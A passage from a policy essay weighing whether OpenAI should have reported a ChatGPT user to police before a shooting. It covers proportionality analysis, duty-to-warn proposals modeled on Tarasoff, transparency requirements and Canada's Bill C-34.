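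Proportionality gives more guidance, although it doesn't apply directly. It tests measures that limit somebody's rights, and not reporting the user did not limit theirs. But the test can still be applied to a hypothetical report. A report would have served a legitimate aim, and it might have worked. The necessity stage would not have ruled it out, because a ban was milder but less effective, since it cannot stop someone who already has a gun.

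The remaining step, weighing, depends on the quality of the evidence. In Alexy's weight formula, a police report might rate as a serious intrusion (4) that is certain to happen (1), and a mass shooting as a serious harm (4), with protecting life given twice the abstract weight of privacy. With reliable evidence of a plan, safety scores 8 against privacy's 4, and the report is justified. With plausible evidence, the two tie at 4. With evidence that is only not evidently false, safety scores 2, and the company should not report. These ratings are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but they show fairly well how strong the evidence must be. If the company "saw no credible plan," its evidence is in the weakest class. A conversation in which the user worked out how to carry out a shooting would be at least one class stronger.

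If OpenAI's description is accurate, its decision not to report the user to the police in June 2025 was defensible, including under the ladder of graded standards, which requires strong evidence of a grave and imminent danger. The exception that Cheon and colleagues propose would not have supported a report either, unless the user had described concrete preparations. If the reviewers had seen ChatGPT helping to plan an attack, the decision was wrong under all of these standards except rational-basis review. OpenAI's word isn't enough to establish what the reviewers saw, so someone independent would have to read the file as it stood that June.

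One reason to report on somewhat weaker evidence is that the police may know things a developer can't see, such as an earlier complaint about the same person or a registered gun. Combined with that information, a report that looks thin on its own may point to a real threat. But officers would also receive the names of many people with nothing else against them because, as in the base-rate example for bans, even a good detector will mostly find harmless people when attackers are this rare.

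In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist agrees that reporting the user to the police would have been better in hindsight, but he thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. The process was better than nothing, since trained people had considered a police report. But the standard they applied, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", was unlikely to cover someone who was dangerous but not yet ready to act. OpenAI apparently had no option between banning the user and going to the police. It has since introduced alerts to parents and to a contact chosen by an adult user, but these mainly concern users who may harm themselves.

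### A duty to warn

The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn potential victims, which courts would apply case by case. The duty would be modeled on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told a psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, and nobody warned the woman before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

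*Tarasoff* fits the lawsuit over the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account well, because his former girlfriend had told OpenAI who she was and what he was doing, so the company knew whom to protect. It fits Tumbler Ridge poorly because, unless the conversations named people or a place, OpenAI had nobody to warn, and a duty to protect an intended victim would not have required it to act.

The comparison with a therapist also has limits. A developer's reviewer reads text from a stranger, without a therapist's knowledge of the patient or professional training in judging danger. Therapists who have a duty to warn must also keep nearly everything else confidential, and developers have accepted no comparable obligation. A company that could be sued for staying silent, but rarely for reporting too much, would also protect itself by sending the police everything that looked suspicious. Lior's emphasis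 on a narrow duty is meant to limit such reports, but a developer would not know how narrow the duty was until courts had decided several cases.

### Publishing the rules before requiring reports

Geist opposes a reporting mandate. He argues that most AI regulation deals with what chatbots tell people, such as bad medical advice, whereas a mandate would require companies to monitor what people write and report suspicious behaviour. The same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. If the threshold for reporting is too low, harmless users could face police investigations.

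Geist would first require companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case and to report each year how often they go to the authorities. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He notes that Canada's AI minister had to meet with executives just to learn what OpenAI's policy was.

Theodore Christakis, another legal scholar, has made a similar complaint about the American system. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary of his 2026 paper, companies decide privately and on a large scale whether to report users to the police, under an emergency framework built for email. The summary adds that companies disclose little about their criteria, how many people they report or how often they are wrong.

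Error rates are the most important of these figures and the hardest to obtain. A developer knows how many reports it sends, but usually only the police learn whether a reported user had a gun. Even the police can't be sure whether someone was dangerous but changed their mind. Still, a developer and a police force could count how many reports led to evidence of a weapon or a plan beyond the conversation itself. Without such a count, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's looser criteria catch more attackers or only more angry people.

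Companies report child sexual abuse material in bulk under the American system, which a 2024 Stanford study cited by Cheon and colleagues found suffered from poor-quality reports and overloaded investigators. Reports about violence would probably be harder to sort, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while an angry paragraph can have many meanings.

Fear of being reported could also keep people from asking for help. The studies of Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden revelations suggest that people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched, and research on suicidal patients has found that some hide their thoughts from clinicians because they fear coercive treatment. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be safer talking to a chatbot that directs them to a counsellor than telling no one. This is a reason to keep the threshold for reporting high and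 to explain it plainly, but it is a weaker reason not to report a user who has named a target and obtained a weapon.

### Canada's bill

Canada has not yet passed a law in response to the shooting. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

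For police reports, the bill follows Geist's approach. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that operators of large chatbots would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that this duty requires transparency but doesn't require reports to the police. OpenAI could keep, loosen or tighten its current criteria, as long as it told the public. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could fine companies up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

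The bill goes further on the conversation itself, requiring the chatbot to interrupt immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The same applies to suicide and self-harm. This provides one option between banning users and reporting them to the police, since it connects them with a person without giving their names to the authorities. It might do little to stop a determined attacker, who can close the window.

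An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions, republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that vague duties and heavy fines will push companies to monitor users more closely. The objection has some merit, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a threat without checking every conversation for one. But the largest developers already do this, and the check can be done without an employee reading anything. The bill also says that safety measures must not "unreasonably or disproportionately" limit users' expression, so the regulator has a form of proportionality test to apply.

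Pressure for tougher rules has continued. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija reported that it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill.

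If Parliament did require companies to search for threats and report them, the law would have to respect the Canadian Charter's protection against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, explains that a law authorising such searches must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. A company that reports users voluntarily may never have to meet that test. The committee could narrow this difference without making searches or reports mandatory. It could require operators to publish which facts lead them to report a user and, with help from the police, how many reports uncovered a real danger.
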